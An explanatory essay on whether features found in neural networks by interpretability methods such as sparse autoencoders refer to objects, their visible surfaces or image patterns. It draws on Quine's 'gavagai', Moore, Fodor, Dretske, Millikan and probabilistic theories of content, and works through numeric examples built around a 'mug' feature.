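# Whether Neural Network Features Refer to Objects or Only to Their Visible Surfaces

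## What a feature is and what it might refer to

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. Much of their work consists of finding and labelling features. A feature is a quantity inside the network that rises and falls with something recognisable in the input, and its label is a short description of it. Suppose a feature in an image model is active for a picture of a mug on a desk and a picture of a mug in someone's hand, and quiet for nearly every picture without a mug. Every picture that shows a mug also shows the mug's visible surface and contains a certain arrangement of light and dark. The feature's activity goes along with all three, so although "mug" is the obvious label, the activity alone does not show which of them the feature refers to, or whether it refers to anything.

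Philosophers of perception argued over a version of this puzzle decades before image models existed, using hands and tomatoes as examples instead of mugs. Neural networks have one advantage for studying it, which is that researchers can record every number inside the system and change any of them. How much that helps depends on which possible referents researchers are trying to tell apart.

### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoder units

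An image model receives a picture as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. Each position in a list is a neuron. A layer with a thousand neurons turns every picture into a thousand activations, which can be treated as one point in a thousand-dimensional activation space.

Early work on image classifiers suggested that single neurons encode single attributes, such as red or a vertical edge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe how researchers came to doubt this as networks grew, and how many now suppose that a network spreads each feature over many neurons, as a direction in activation space. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the idea as a sum:

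$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for one picture, each $v_i$ is the unit-length direction of one feature, and $a_i$ is the strength of that feature in the picture. There may be more features than neurons, which is called superposition. This works if only a few of the $a_i$ are nonzero in any picture and the directions are nearly perpendicular. The inner product of $x$ and $v_i$ is then close to $a_i$. For example, if a picture contains the mug direction at strength 3, a wood-grain direction at 2 and a shadow direction at 1, and the last two overlap with the mug direction by 0.05 and −0.02, the inner product with the mug direction is 3 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 3.08.

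Nobody knows the directions in advance. To find them, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few units from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns $x$ into a long list of numbers $f_i$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each $f_i$ by a direction of its own and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. In the common version, training minimises

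$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

where the left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Neither term contains anything about mugs. The sparse autoencoder never receives the scene, or even the picture, only the activations. If one of its units turns out to track mugs, its training objective gave no preference to mugs over the fronts of mugs.

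Researchers' choices in setting up the autoencoder also affect the dictionary. Williams and colleagues discuss "feature splitting", in which different setups produce more or fewer units, of finer or coarser grain. A larger dictionary might split the mug unit into one unit for mugs seen from above and another for mugs seen from the side. That could look like evidence that the network represents surfaces, even though a smaller dictionary trained on the same activations had found a single unit for both views. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a related problem. If a layer stores two sets of features at once, the second being the first rotated by a matrix $A$, an autoencoder will tend to find both $v_i$ and $Av_i$, two directions for one concept. They say it is an open question whether real networks do this often.

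Adding feature vectors doesn't record how the things they represent are related. The sum of a "duck" vector and a "capybara" vector is the same whichever animal sits on top. Similarly, a network could have one feature for the front of a mug and another for the back, both active, and still have nothing that represents the two surfaces as parts of the same mug.

A feature is a neuron, a direction or a sparse autoencoder unit that researchers treat as one unit of what a network represents. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, defines a feature more minimally as a subspace of the representation space, and holds that whether the subspace means anything is a separate empirical question.

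### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" has a second use, which causes much confusion. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects passages from well-known interpretability papers in which a feature is sometimes a curve detector inside the model and sometimes the colour red or a dog's snout, out in the world. Philosophers call the internal activity that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content.

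For the mug feature, the vehicle is activity along one direction in one layer. A researcher can locate it exactly, measure it on a million pictures and still not know its content. The essay gives the example of a vision model that might represent dogs or only fluffy-looking things. Finding the responsible neurons does not show which. The referent is the thing in the world that the content picks out.

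Machine learning researchers often call any activation pattern a representation. Williams and colleagues adopt the stricter philosophical sense, in which a representation must not only correlate with something but also have the function of carrying information about the world and so driving suitable behaviour. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts senses of the term by what they require of an internal state: that it carry information, that the information be useful to the system and in a format the system could use, or that the system actually use it. If carrying information is enough, a state's content is far too broad. The paper's example is a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. The cell's response correlates with an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, so on the informational reading it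 plausibly represents all three. The same problem applies to the mug feature, which has even more candidates for what it represents.

### The candidate referents

The image pattern, an arrangement of pixel values, is closest to the network in the causal chain. The facing surface is further back, and is the part of the mug's outside that sends light to the camera. The bounding surface is the whole outside, including the back and the base. The solid body is the ceramic object itself, which has an interior and persists through time.

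"Surface" is an ambiguous word in this list. Galton (2007), in *On the Paradoxical Nature of Surfaces*, observes that surfaces seem to be material, since they can be rough or wooden, yet seem to take up no volume. He separates the surface as an object from the surface as a location. The distinction matters for the test of weight because someone can scrape off a mug's glaze and weigh it, but a geometrical boundary has no weight.

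Other candidates are stranger than the solid body, and are modelled on those the philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised for the word "rabbit". The feature might refer to undetached mug parts, such as a handle still joined to its mug, or to momentary stages in the mug's history.

| Candidates | What could separate them | What differs | Could one still image show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image pattern / facing surface | A flat photograph of a mug | The pattern is there, but the surface facing the camera is paper | Only if glare, grain or the edge of the paper shows |
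| Facing surface / bounding surface | A change of viewpoint | A different part of the outside faces the camera; the whole outside is the same | No, it takes at least two views |
| Bounding surface / solid body | Breaking or weighing the thing | A double-walled plastic copy has the same outside, weighs less and breaks differently | Only indirectly, through a chipped edge or the reading on a scale |
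| Solid body / undetached parts | Counting | There is one mug and there are many parts | Yes, if something in the network counts |
| Solid body / momentary stages | Tracking | One mug lasts the whole minute; each stage is over at once | No, it takes a sequence |

The table compares the candidates themselves. The feature's activity may not differ in all of these cases, and for some pairs it cannot differ.

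A network without randomness computes its activations from the pixels, so a photograph of a mug that produces exactly the same pixels as the mug itself also produces the same activations. When the input is the photograph, a feature's activity is correct if the feature refers to the image pattern, but mistaken if it refers to a ceramic surface, because no such surface is present.

The image pattern is also hard to rule out, because a pattern can be defined to fit whatever the feature does. Any feature in a model that takes one image at a time is active for some set of images, and membership in that set is a property of images that matches the feature's activity perfectly. Although experiments can rule out simple patterns, such as a pale ellipse above a pale rectangle with a loop at one side, no record of activations can rule out a pattern defined as whatever makes the feature active.

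Other candidates always occur together. Wherever there is a mug, there are also its bounding surface, its undetached parts, and its current stage, and none of these occurs without a mug. A feature that is active for one is therefore active for all of them in every possible scene, and it correlates equally with each. Counting and tracking can distinguish the candidates, but only if something else in the network counts or tracks. Even then, someone who holds that the feature refers to mug parts can reinterpret "the same mug" as "part of the same mug" and get the right count.

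The facing surface belongs on that list as long as the mug stays in view, because an opaque mug is in view exactly when some of its surface is. If a cereal box completely hides the mug, the mug is still on the table but none of its surface is visible. A video model therefore offers evidence here that a still-image model does not. A half-mug glued to a wall, as in a shop display, tests something slightly different. Its front is shaped like a mug's front but isn't the front of a mug, so the display can separate mugs from mug-shaped fronts, but not from the fronts of actual mugs.

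Joshi and colleagues say that hypotheses form an equivalence class when the available interactions with a model cannot distinguish them. The class can shrink when a new kind of interaction becomes possible. Their example is two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet. For the mug feature, the obvious new interaction would be to trace which other features in the network it feeds and how they use it.

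### Hands, tomatoes and Marr's two stages

G. E. Moore gave the best-known version of the surface question in 1925. He asked his readers to look at their right hand and pick out what was strictly given to them in seeing it. He argued that the hand itself was not given, because a hand has another side and bones inside. On his analysis, "this is a human hand" means roughly that there is exactly one thing which is a human hand and has this surface as part of its surface. He was less sure whether even the surface is given, because someone who sees double has two images of one surface, and two things cannot both be identical with one. The hand example thus involves the same chain as the mug example, from image to facing surface to body.

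Thompson Clarke discussed the argument in 1965 using a drawing of a tomato and a viewer. If we mark the parts the viewer can see and cross out the rest, he appears to see only the front. Clarke compared this with a tomato whose near quarter someone has cut off and left standing in front of the remainder. There the viewer does see just a piece. Someone looking at a whole tomato in the ordinary way seems to see more than that, so "he sees only the front" cannot be the harmless truism that some philosophers took it for. Clarke ultimately denied that it is true of ordinary seeing. Later writers cite him for the view that whether someone sees the object or only its front depends on the context in which one asks.

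Those who did think it a truism offered a useful comparison with touch. A coin leaning against a wall touches the building by touching a tiny patch of brick, and nobody concludes that it touches the patch and not the building. Similarly, light from a mug's facing surface activates the mug feature, but this gives no reason to think the feature refers to either that surface or the mug.

Philosophers still disagree about what visual experience normally presents. Matthen, in *Some Principles of Ephemeral Vision*, starts from the proposition that it is normally structured around material masses with continuous surfaces, and notes that others contest this on many grounds. *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* argues that material objects have a special look, which a face in a mirror or a person in a picture lacks. That may well be right about human vision, but it is hard to see how to apply it to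 an image classifier, because there is no agreement that a classifier has any experience to consult.

The neuroscientist David Marr framed the question in computational terms, without appealing to experience. In *Vision* (1982), he proposed that the visual system builds a "2½-D sketch", which records the depth and orientation of each visible patch of surface relative to the viewer. From this it derives a 3D model, which describes the shape in coordinates fixed to the object. As a viewer walks around a mug, the sketch changes, but the 3D model remains that of an upright cylinder, open at the top, with a handle on its side.

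These stages do not show that the sketch refers to a surface and the model to an object, because a coordinate system is a property of the vehicle, not the referent. "A mug, 40 centimetres away, handle to the left" is a viewer-centred description of a solid body. An object-centred description of shape fits the double-walled plastic copy as well as it fits the ceramic mug, so even a perfect 3D model in Marr's sense would not determine whether it refers to the bounding surface or the solid body.

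### Why the referent matters for interpretability

On ordinary pictures, it makes no difference whether the label "mug" means the object or its front. But suppose an engineer relies on a feature with that label to detect mugs in a kitchen robot's vision system. If the feature refers to an image pattern, it should be active for a poster of a mug, and the engineer needs another check before the robot reaches out. If someone puts a cereal box in front of a real mug, a feature for facing surfaces should become inactive, but a feature for bodies, in a system with memory, should stay active, and the robot should not put a plate down in that spot. The label "mug" could describe any of these features, and the engineer who wrote it may never have considered which one it meant.

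The weights, not the referent, cause this behaviour. To make a claim about the referent is to predict how the feature will behave in untested cases and to set a standard for calling some of that behaviour an error. Joshi and colleagues find that interpretability papers on language models often make such predictions on weak evidence. A label can predict when a feature is active on held-out text without establishing the feature's causal role, and findings that hold on a test set frequently fail when the inputs change. Held-out photographs of mugs would have the same weakness, because nearly all of them show an ordinary mug from the front, where all the candidate referents in the table lead to the same prediction.

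## Why correlation does not settle what a feature refers to

Quine introduced undetached parts and momentary stages in a story about translation. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagined a linguist among speakers of a language that no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". Quine's argument that no evidence could favour this entry over all its rivals goes roughly like this:

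1. The linguist says "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes the answers. Speakers agree when a rabbit is in view and disagree when none is.
2. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a momentary stage in a rabbit's life. "Rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" and "rabbit stage" therefore predict the same answers, even in situations the linguist hasn't tried.
3. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it.
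4. The linguist could ask how many gavagai there are, or whether this one is the same as that one. A rabbit has many parts, so the answers ought to differ. But the linguist has to translate the local words for "same" and "how many" too.
5. If the phrase that seemed to mean "is the same as" really means "belongs to the same rabbit as", the answers fit "undetached rabbit part" after all. A change elsewhere in the dictionary can always absorb the difference.

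As Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, summarise it, infinitely many referents fit whatever evidence the linguist gathers.

An interpretability researcher seems better placed than the linguist, but step 2 holds even if she knows the mug feature's activity for every possible scene, since mugs and their undetached parts always occur together. If $B$ stands for "the feature is active", $M$ for "a mug is in view" and $U$ for "an undetached mug part is in view", then

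$$\Pr(M \,\&\, B) = \Pr(U \,\&\, B), \qquad \Pr(M \,\&\, \lnot B) = \Pr(U \,\&\, \lnot B)$$

Any measure of association calculated from these probabilities has the same value for mugs as for mug parts.

### Wolves, snow and rabbits

People often attach Quine's name to a much more ordinary failure. An image classifier trained on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow came to equate snowy landscapes with wolves. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) puts this classifier in the position of Quine's linguist, with no way to tell whether "wolf" refers to the animal or the snow.

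The comparison holds only within the training set, where wolves and snow always appeared together. A few photographs of wolves on grass and of empty ski slopes would expose the mistake, and training on enough of them would probably remove it. But no photograph can show a mug without undetached mug parts, or the parts without the mug. Demichelis suggests that "gavagai" might mean the rabbit's ears, whiskers or head, but these can be tested separately from the rabbit, just as snow can be tested separately from wolves. For example, a rabbit with its ears hidden behind a log would test whether the word means "ears".

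So it matters whether two candidate referents just happened to occur together in a dataset or could never occur apart. The mug and its facing surface fall between these two cases, since a shop display can have a mug-like surface without a mug.

### A causal chain and a logical chain

The view that a state refers to what causes it faces two problems distinct from Quine's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates both with a mental state that is supposed to mean *dog* but is also caused by foxes seen from far away. The disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor made famous in 1984, is to explain why the state means *dog*, so that applying it to a fox is a mistake, rather than *dog or fox*, so that it is correct. A theory that always gives the wider answer leaves no room for error. The distality problem is to explain why the state means the dog rather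 than the retinal image through which the dog causes it.

The philosophers Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, draw the problems as two chains that cross. Here is their diagram with a mug in it:

```
                     mug or cut-out front
                              ⇑
someone puts a mug down  →   mug   →  pattern in the image  →  feature active
                              ⇑
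                           blue mug
```

Single arrows mean "causes" and double arrows mean "logically entails". The distality problem concerns the row, which runs from earlier events to later ones. The disjunction problem concerns the column, where each step up makes a weaker claim about the same moment. A feature that means "blue mug" is wrong when a white mug activates it, whereas one that means "mug or cut-out front" is right about nearly anything that activates it. Roche and Sober point out that theLATTER problem does not depend on the word "or". In their example of a frog that snaps at flies and sometimes at pellets, "small dark object" raises the same difficulty as "fly or pellet".

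The facing surface has a place on both chains. "A mug-like facing surface is in view" belongs in the column above "mug", because every mug in view presents such a surface and some other things do too. The front of one particular mug belongs in the row, between the mug and the image, because the light comes from there. An undetached mug part has no separate place in the row, because it is present at the same moment as the mug, or in the column, because the presence of either entails the presence of the other. A theory could therefore solve the disjunction and distality problems completely without answering Quine's argument.

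### An example with 505 images

Suppose a collection of 10,000 photographs contains 500 of real mugs and 5 of cut-outs shaped and painted to look like the front of a mug. The mug feature is active on 450 of the mugs, 4 of the cut-outs and nothing else. Precision is the share of active images that a label fits, and recall is the share of fitting images on which the feature is active.

| Label | Images it fits | Precision | Recall |
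|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 500 | 450/454 = 0.991 | 450/500 = 0.900 |
| Mug-like facing surface | 505 | 454/454 = 1.000 | 454/505 = 0.899 |
| Undetached mug part | 500 | 450/454 = 0.991 | 450/500 = 0.900 |

The labels "mug" and "mug-like facing surface" differ by 0.009 in precision and 0.001 in recall. Precision is higher for the surface label, but that label fits everything "mug" fits and more, so its precision can't be lower, whatever the feature refers to. The difference is therefore not evidence that the feature refers to surfaces.

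Five cut-outs are also too few to estimate the feature's response rate precisely. A response to 4 out of 5 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.99 for the true rate. If the collection had 500 cut-outs and the feature were active on 400, the precision of "mug" would fall to 450/850, or 0.529, while "mug-like facing surface" would still have a precision of 1.000. "Mug" would then clearly be a poor description of when the feature is active.

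Someone could claim that the feature refers to mugs and misrepresents 400 cut-outs as mugs. This claim is defensible, because a person fooled by the cut-outs 400 times has 400 false beliefs about mugs rather than 400 true beliefs about mug-like surfaces. The data establish what activates the feature, but determining what it refers to also requires a theory of how causes fix reference. The obvious place to look for such a theory is in the probabilities themselves.

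### Eight probabilistic theories and 240 hybrids

Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, examined theories that use only a list of possible causes and the probabilities that connect them to a state. They began with eight basic theories, two of which are equivalent. In the table below, $X$ is a candidate referent and $B$ is again the feature's activity. The last column applies each theory to the collection with 5 cut-outs, with "mug" and "mug-like facing surface" as the only candidates.

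| The feature refers to $X$ if and only if | Can it solve the disjunction problem? | Can it solve the distality problem? | Result for the mug feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Pr(X \mid B) = 1$ | No | No | Surface |
| $\Pr(B \mid X) = 1$ | Yes | No | Neither |
| $\Pr(X \mid B) > \Pr(X)$, or equivalently $\Pr(B \mid X) > \Pr(B)$ | Yes | No | Both |
| $\Pr(X \mid B)$ is higher than for any rival | No | Yes | Surface |
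| $\Pr(B \mid X)$ is higher than for any rival | Yes | No | Mug, by 0.001 |
| $\Pr(X \mid B) - \Pr(X)$ is higher than for any rival | Yes | No | Surface |
| $\Pr(B \mid X) - \Pr(B)$ is higher than for any rival | Yes | No | Mug, by 0.001 |

(The bottom row subtracts the same $\Pr(B)$ from every candidate, so it always gives the same answer as $\Pr(B \mid X)$ on its own. Roche and Sober count the two as different theories, but nothing in their result depends on it.)

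A "yes" in the table means only that a theory gives the right answer under some possible set of probabilities, however unrealistic. No theory has a "yes" in both columns.

The theories that fail on the disjunction problem fail for the same reason that precision favored the surface. If cut-outs sometimes activate the feature, then "mug or cut-out" is more probable than "mug" when the feature is active, and the probability of "mug" must be less than 1.

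The failure on distality takes one more step. Let $C$ be the pattern that a mug produces in the image. Once the pattern is there, it makes no further difference to the feature whether a mug produced it, and so

$$\Pr(B \mid X) = \Pr(C \mid X)\Pr(B \mid C) + \Pr(\lnot C \mid X)\Pr(B \mid \lnot C)$$

This is a weighted average of the feature's response with the pattern and its response without it. An average can't exceed the larger of the two, and it is lower whenever mugs sometimes fail to produce the pattern. If mugs produce the pattern 90% of the time, and the feature is active in 95% of images with the pattern and 1% of those without, then $\Pr(B \mid X)$ is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.856, compared with 0.95 given the pattern.

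Ranking by $\Pr(X \mid B)$ can avoid this. A mug may produce different patterns on different occasions, so when the feature is active, a mug can be more probable than any single pattern. But the ranking may still not favor the mug, because "one of those patterns" is also a candidate and may be at least as probable.

Combining the theories doesn't help. Roche and Sober joined the seven distinct theories in every possible way, first with "and" and then with "or", which gives 120 hybrids of each sort. An "and" hybrid excludes the mug if any one of its components always does, and an "or" hybrid admits the image pattern or the disjunction if any one of its components always does. This rules out all but one of the 240 hybrids, and the last one also fails on distality. Replacing these measures with the ordinary correlation coefficient, or with mutual information averaged over all outcomes, doesn't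 solve the distality problem either.

They did find one theory that passes both tests. It ranks candidates by

$$\Pr(X \mid B)^2 - \Pr(X)^2$$

Roche and Sober admit that the formula looks strange, and ask why anyone should square the probabilities instead of cubing them. The formula also fails a slightly stricter disjunction test, in which the unwanted cause raises the probability of the state. The cut-outs do raise it, since the feature is active on 4.5% of the 10,000 images in the collection and 80% of the cut-outs. Roche and Sober offer the formula as a reason to keep looking, which seems about right.

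Their other suggestion is to change the question. Instead of asking what makes it true that a state refers to flies, Roche and Sober ask what would count as evidence for that hypothesis, and use a standard statistical score, the Akaike Information Criterion, to compare causal models:

$$\mathrm{AIC}(M) = \ln \Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{fitted } M) - k$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters and a higher score means better expected predictions. Suppose a model in which flies cause the state has one parameter and gives the data a probability of 0.1. A rival with ten retinal patterns, each with a parameter of its own, gives them 0.9. The scores are −3.303 and −10.105, so the model with the distant cause wins despite its worse fit.

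According to a footnote, however, if all ten patterns raise the probability of the state by the same amount, they can share one parameter, and the retinal model then has the best score, −1.105. This is a problem for interpreting the mug feature, because researchers tend to be impressed when a feature responds equally to a mug from every angle, and in that case the model with the nearer cause needs only one parameter. "Mug" and "undetached mug part" always tie because they fit equally well with the same number of parameters.

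### Mutual information and the wrong link

Cognitive scientists have proposed theories of this general kind in earnest. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, discuss two of them. Chris Eliasmith holds that a neural state represents whichever of its causes has the highest statistical dependence with it across all stimulus conditions. Marius Usher measures the dependence with mutual information, which for a single feature and a single candidate is

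$$\log \frac{\Pr(B \mid X)}{\Pr(B)}$$

and is large when the candidate makes the feature's activity much more likely than usual. Usher sets two conditions. The feature must carry more information about mugs than about anything else, and mugs must be more probable given this feature than given any other feature. The second condition deals with a feature for crockery in general. Even if mugs activate it more reliably than plates do, a mug is a safer bet when the mug feature is active than when the crockery feature is, so the crockery feature doesn't refer to mugs.

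Usher and Eliasmith can allow for some errors because neither proposal requires certainty. Fred Dretske's earlier theory had trouble with error because it held that a state carries the information that a mug is present only if a mug is then certain to be there.

Artiga and Sebastián object that the proposals pick out the wrong part of the causal chain as what is represented. Suppose activity in part of the brain's face area depends more closely on faces than on any other object. It will normally depend even more closely on activity earlier in the visual system, because faces affect it only through that activity. On the mutual-information theories, it would then represent other neurons. Artiga and Sebastián present this as a plausible claim about brains, but the weighted average above, which comes from Roche and Sober's proof, shows that for Usher's first condition this must be true whenever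 the earlier activity screens off the face. The same problem arises in an image model, where a feature in layer 20 depends on mugs only through layer 19, and layer 19 predicts the feature's activity better than anything in the world does.

Eliasmith responds by disqualifying any referent that is connected to the state by an internal computation. This rules out layer 19 but not the pixels or the facing surface, which are outside the network. Artiga and Sebastián add that the rule excludes too much, since some brain states do represent other states of the brain or body.

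They have two further objections that also apply well to artificial networks. One concerns how common things are. Droneflies mimic bees, and a predator's brain state might be active for 60% of bees and 60% of droneflies. If 40% of these insects are bees and 60% are droneflies, droneflies cause most of the state's activity. Yet it is hard to explain why the predator avoids droneflies, which are harmless food, unless the state means something like *bee*. A theory based on how common each insect is implies that someone could change what the state means by killing some bees. It also implies that a researcher could change what the mug feature refers to by adding cut-outs to the dataset.

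The other objection is that two features could both refer to mugs, but one of them will nearly always be the slightly better indicator, and by Usher's second condition the other then doesn't refer to mugs at all. Feature splitting could produce such pairs in a sparse autoencoder, so on this theory what a unit refers to could depend on the dictionary's size.

Artiga and Sebastián think that a feature's function might determine which of its correlations fixes what it refers to. If so, they say, it is no longer clear what the statistics add.

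### Fodor's answer and Gates's objection

Fodor's own solution to the disjunction problem depends on what would happen if the causal connections were different. Cut-outs activate the mug feature only because they look like mugs. If mugs could no longer activate it, cut-outs couldn't either, but a better feature could stop responding to cut-outs and still respond to mugs. The connection with cut-outs therefore depends on the connection with mugs and not the other way round, which Fodor called asymmetric dependence. On his theory, this means that the feature refers to mugs and its responses to cut-outs are errors, even if cut-outs outnumber mugs a hundred to one.

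But mugs and undetached mug parts have no such asymmetry. Anything that activates the feature by being a mug also activates it by having mug parts, so nobody can break the feature's connection with one and keep its connection with the other. The philosopher Gary Gates raised the Quinean problem against Fodor in "The Price of Information", and Fodor replied in a chapter of *The Elm and the Expert*.

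The dispute resurfaced when Gualtiero asked, in a philosophy blog post titled *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, whether attempts to explain content in natural terms had failed. Daniel Weiskopf, who learned the argument from Gates, replied that Gates had made a good case against Fodor's solution and most plausible variants of it. The only way forward he knew of was to make very strong assumptions about which properties can fix content. For example, one might simply assume that being a mug can fix what a feature refers to but being an undetached mug part can't. Weiskopf suspected that such assumptions are not naturalistic, and it is hard to see what in a network's weights could support them.

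### Three responses to Quine

Quine thought that "gavagai" refers to rabbits on one scheme of translation and to rabbit parts on another, and that no fact, not even one known only to the speaker, makes either scheme the correct one. He thought the same of English. This makes labelling features easier, because if the word "mug" is no more definite than the feature, it is as good a label as any. A robot also reaches for the same spot whether its feature refers to mugs or to undetached mug parts. But the difference between a mug and a cut-out, or a wolf and a snowdrift, still matters, because those candidates lead to different predictions.

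Frances Egan, who also answered Gualtiero's question, agrees that the natural relations on offer hold for cow stages and undetached cow parts as much as for cows, and doubts that minor adjustments will change this. Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, count her among those who think that content depends partly on what researchers are trying to explain. They defend the view with an experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues from 2013. Monkeys watched a cloud of moving red and green dots and judged either the main direction of movement or the main colour, depending on a cue. The same population of neurons in the prefrontal cortex carried both. A toy version needs only two neurons:

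$$n_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}X + \tfrac{1}{2}Y, \qquad n_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}X - \tfrac{1}{2}Y$$

If the motion signal $X$ is 6 and the colour signal $Y$ is 2, the neurons have activities 4 and 2. The sum of these activities equals the motion signal, and their difference equals the colour signal.

Hacohen and Vishne then argue that representation is exclusive, in that a state that represents red doesn't thereby represent "red or moving left". One state can have two exclusive contents only relative to two different things, such as two tasks, just as a person could be legally married to different spouses in different countries. Both tasks exist in nature, they say, but nothing in nature is a reason to consider one without the other. Researchers choose to consider just one, so their interests help determine the content.

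This last step does not seem to follow, because a town can be north of one city and south of another without anybody choosing which city to consider. The example is also less directly relevant to interpretability than it might seem, because a researcher who treats each direction in activation space as a feature would say that the monkeys' neurons contain two features with one content each.

The view is more persuasive when a single feature has several candidate referents. An engineer who wants a robot to pick up mugs will count the feature's response to a cut-out of a mug as an error, while one who wants to find mug-shaped things in a shop window will not, and perhaps neither is overlooking anything. But Hacohen and Vishne accept that a state must objectively track what it represents, so a feature that detects snow does not represent wolves, whatever the engineer's purpose.

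Eric Thomson gave a more empirical reply in the discussion of Gualtiero's post. Visual systems appear to track individual objects and count small numbers of them. If researchers found a tracking mechanism that assigns one marker to a whole rabbit and two when a film shows the rabbit coming apart, that would be some evidence that the system represents whole objects, particularly if people's reports of what they see changed at the same moment. Josh Weisberg doubted that vision makes distinctions fine enough to separate a rabbit from a collection of undetached rabbit parts. Quine's fifth step supports this doubt, since one can always say that the markers count groups of parts that belong together. But this interpretation has to mention rabbits to define "belong together", which gives anyone who prefers simple hypotheses a reason to reject it. Quine could answer that the preference for simplicity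 is ours and not that of whoever is watching the rabbit.

Counting is better at distinguishing objects from their visible surfaces than from the alternatives Quine invented. When a mug stands behind a table leg, its visible surface is split into two patches, one on each side of the leg, but there is only one mug. If another part of the network does the counting, it should get two when it counts visible patches and one when it counts objects.

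## Theories that fix a referent by function, training and use

Artiga and Sebastián suggest that a feature's function determines which of its correlations fixes what it refers to, an idea with a long history in philosophy. A heart, for example, pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a by-product. A heart that has stopped beating still has this function but fails to perform it.

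The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) surveys teleosemantic theories, which explain content by function. Most define a part's function by its history, as whatever earlier parts of its type did that led natural selection, or learning, to keep them. On this view, if the mug feature has the function of marking mugs, its activity for a cut-out is a mistake, however common cut-outs are. But "marking mugs" and "marking mug-like surfaces" may both describe the same history, so the history may not settle which is the feature's function.

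### Dretske's bacteria

Dretske called the strict relation in his earlier theory "indication", and it left no room for error. In 1986 he proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, even when it fails to indicate it.

He found a problem for this proposal in certain sea bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards sediment with little oxygen in it. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The magnets seem to have indicated the wrong place for low oxygen, but their function might equally be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Selection favoured indicating both, because the bacteria's ancestors found the sediment by following the field. A second detector, for light, wouldn't help, since the function could then be to indicate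 "magnetic north or dim light".

Dretske used learning to explain why an animal's state refers to an object rather than to nearer causes, such as the sights and sounds by which the animal detects it. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, illustrates this with a kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight or sound and can learn further signs, such as a smell. Any list of sights and sounds is incomplete once the rat has learned the smell, and the rat may learn more signs later. No fixed list of nearer causes therefore matches the state's function, so on Dretske's rule the state refers to the snake.

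Most image models fail this test. A model that takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each value, has a finite number of possible inputs. The mug feature is active for some subset of those inputs, and the subset is fixed once training ends. Under Dretske's rule, nothing makes the feature refer to a mug rather than to membership of that subset.

Dretske's rule narrows the referent further if a robot keeps learning. The robot might recognise mugs first by camera, later by the feel of a handle, and later still by the ring of a spoon against the side. It can hear the ring when the mug is hidden in a closed cupboard, and the sound depends on the thickness of the mug's wall and any cracks in it. The rule therefore excludes the facing surface and gives some reason to prefer the solid body to its outer shape. It doesn't distinguish the mug from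 its undetached parts, which ring at the same time.

The rule has the awkward consequence that an animal's inborn vision would represent nothing definite until the animal learned something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske seems to have given up the general requirement by 1988.

### Frog food and small dark things

In Ruth Millikan's theory, the content of a representation depends on how a system uses it. A producer makes the representation and a consumer uses it, and selection or learning has designed the two to work together. The content is what must be true for the consumer to succeed in the way that consumers of its kind succeeded in the past. When a frog sees something small, dark and moving, its visual system produces a signal and its prey-catching system flicks out the tongue. This fed the frog's ancestors when there was food in front of them. The signal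 therefore means "frog food here", and a frog that snaps at an inedible pellet has made a mistake.

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga explains why light doesn't count as the referent of the neurons that guide dragonflies to their prey with about 95% success, even though there would be no signal without it. The method is to hold the signal fixed and ask what else its consumer, the dragonfly's motor system, needed. Once the neurons are active, the motor system still needs a mosquito but no longer needs the light.

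The consumer of the mug feature might be the part of a robot that closes a gripper. In successful grasps at a given level of feature activity, the fingers meet a far side as well as a near one, and whatever is between them doesn't collapse. A facing surface alone would not be enough, so under Millikan's rule the feature refers to the solid body, or at least to something rigid with a back.

The rule does not fully settle which property of the body the feature represents. Artiga points out that the dragonfly succeeded partly because the mosquito was nutritious, small and free of poison. Similarly, it helped that the mug was dry, was light enough to lift and had a handle. This ambiguity matters less here because these are all properties of the same mug.

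Pietroski raised a more worrying case. His imaginary kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy being in it, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf. But the kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag, and might not recognise a snorf if they saw one. Millikan accepts the result. She argues that a state can represent something other than its cause, since otherwise a tortoise couldn't represent food, whose nutritiousness is invisible.

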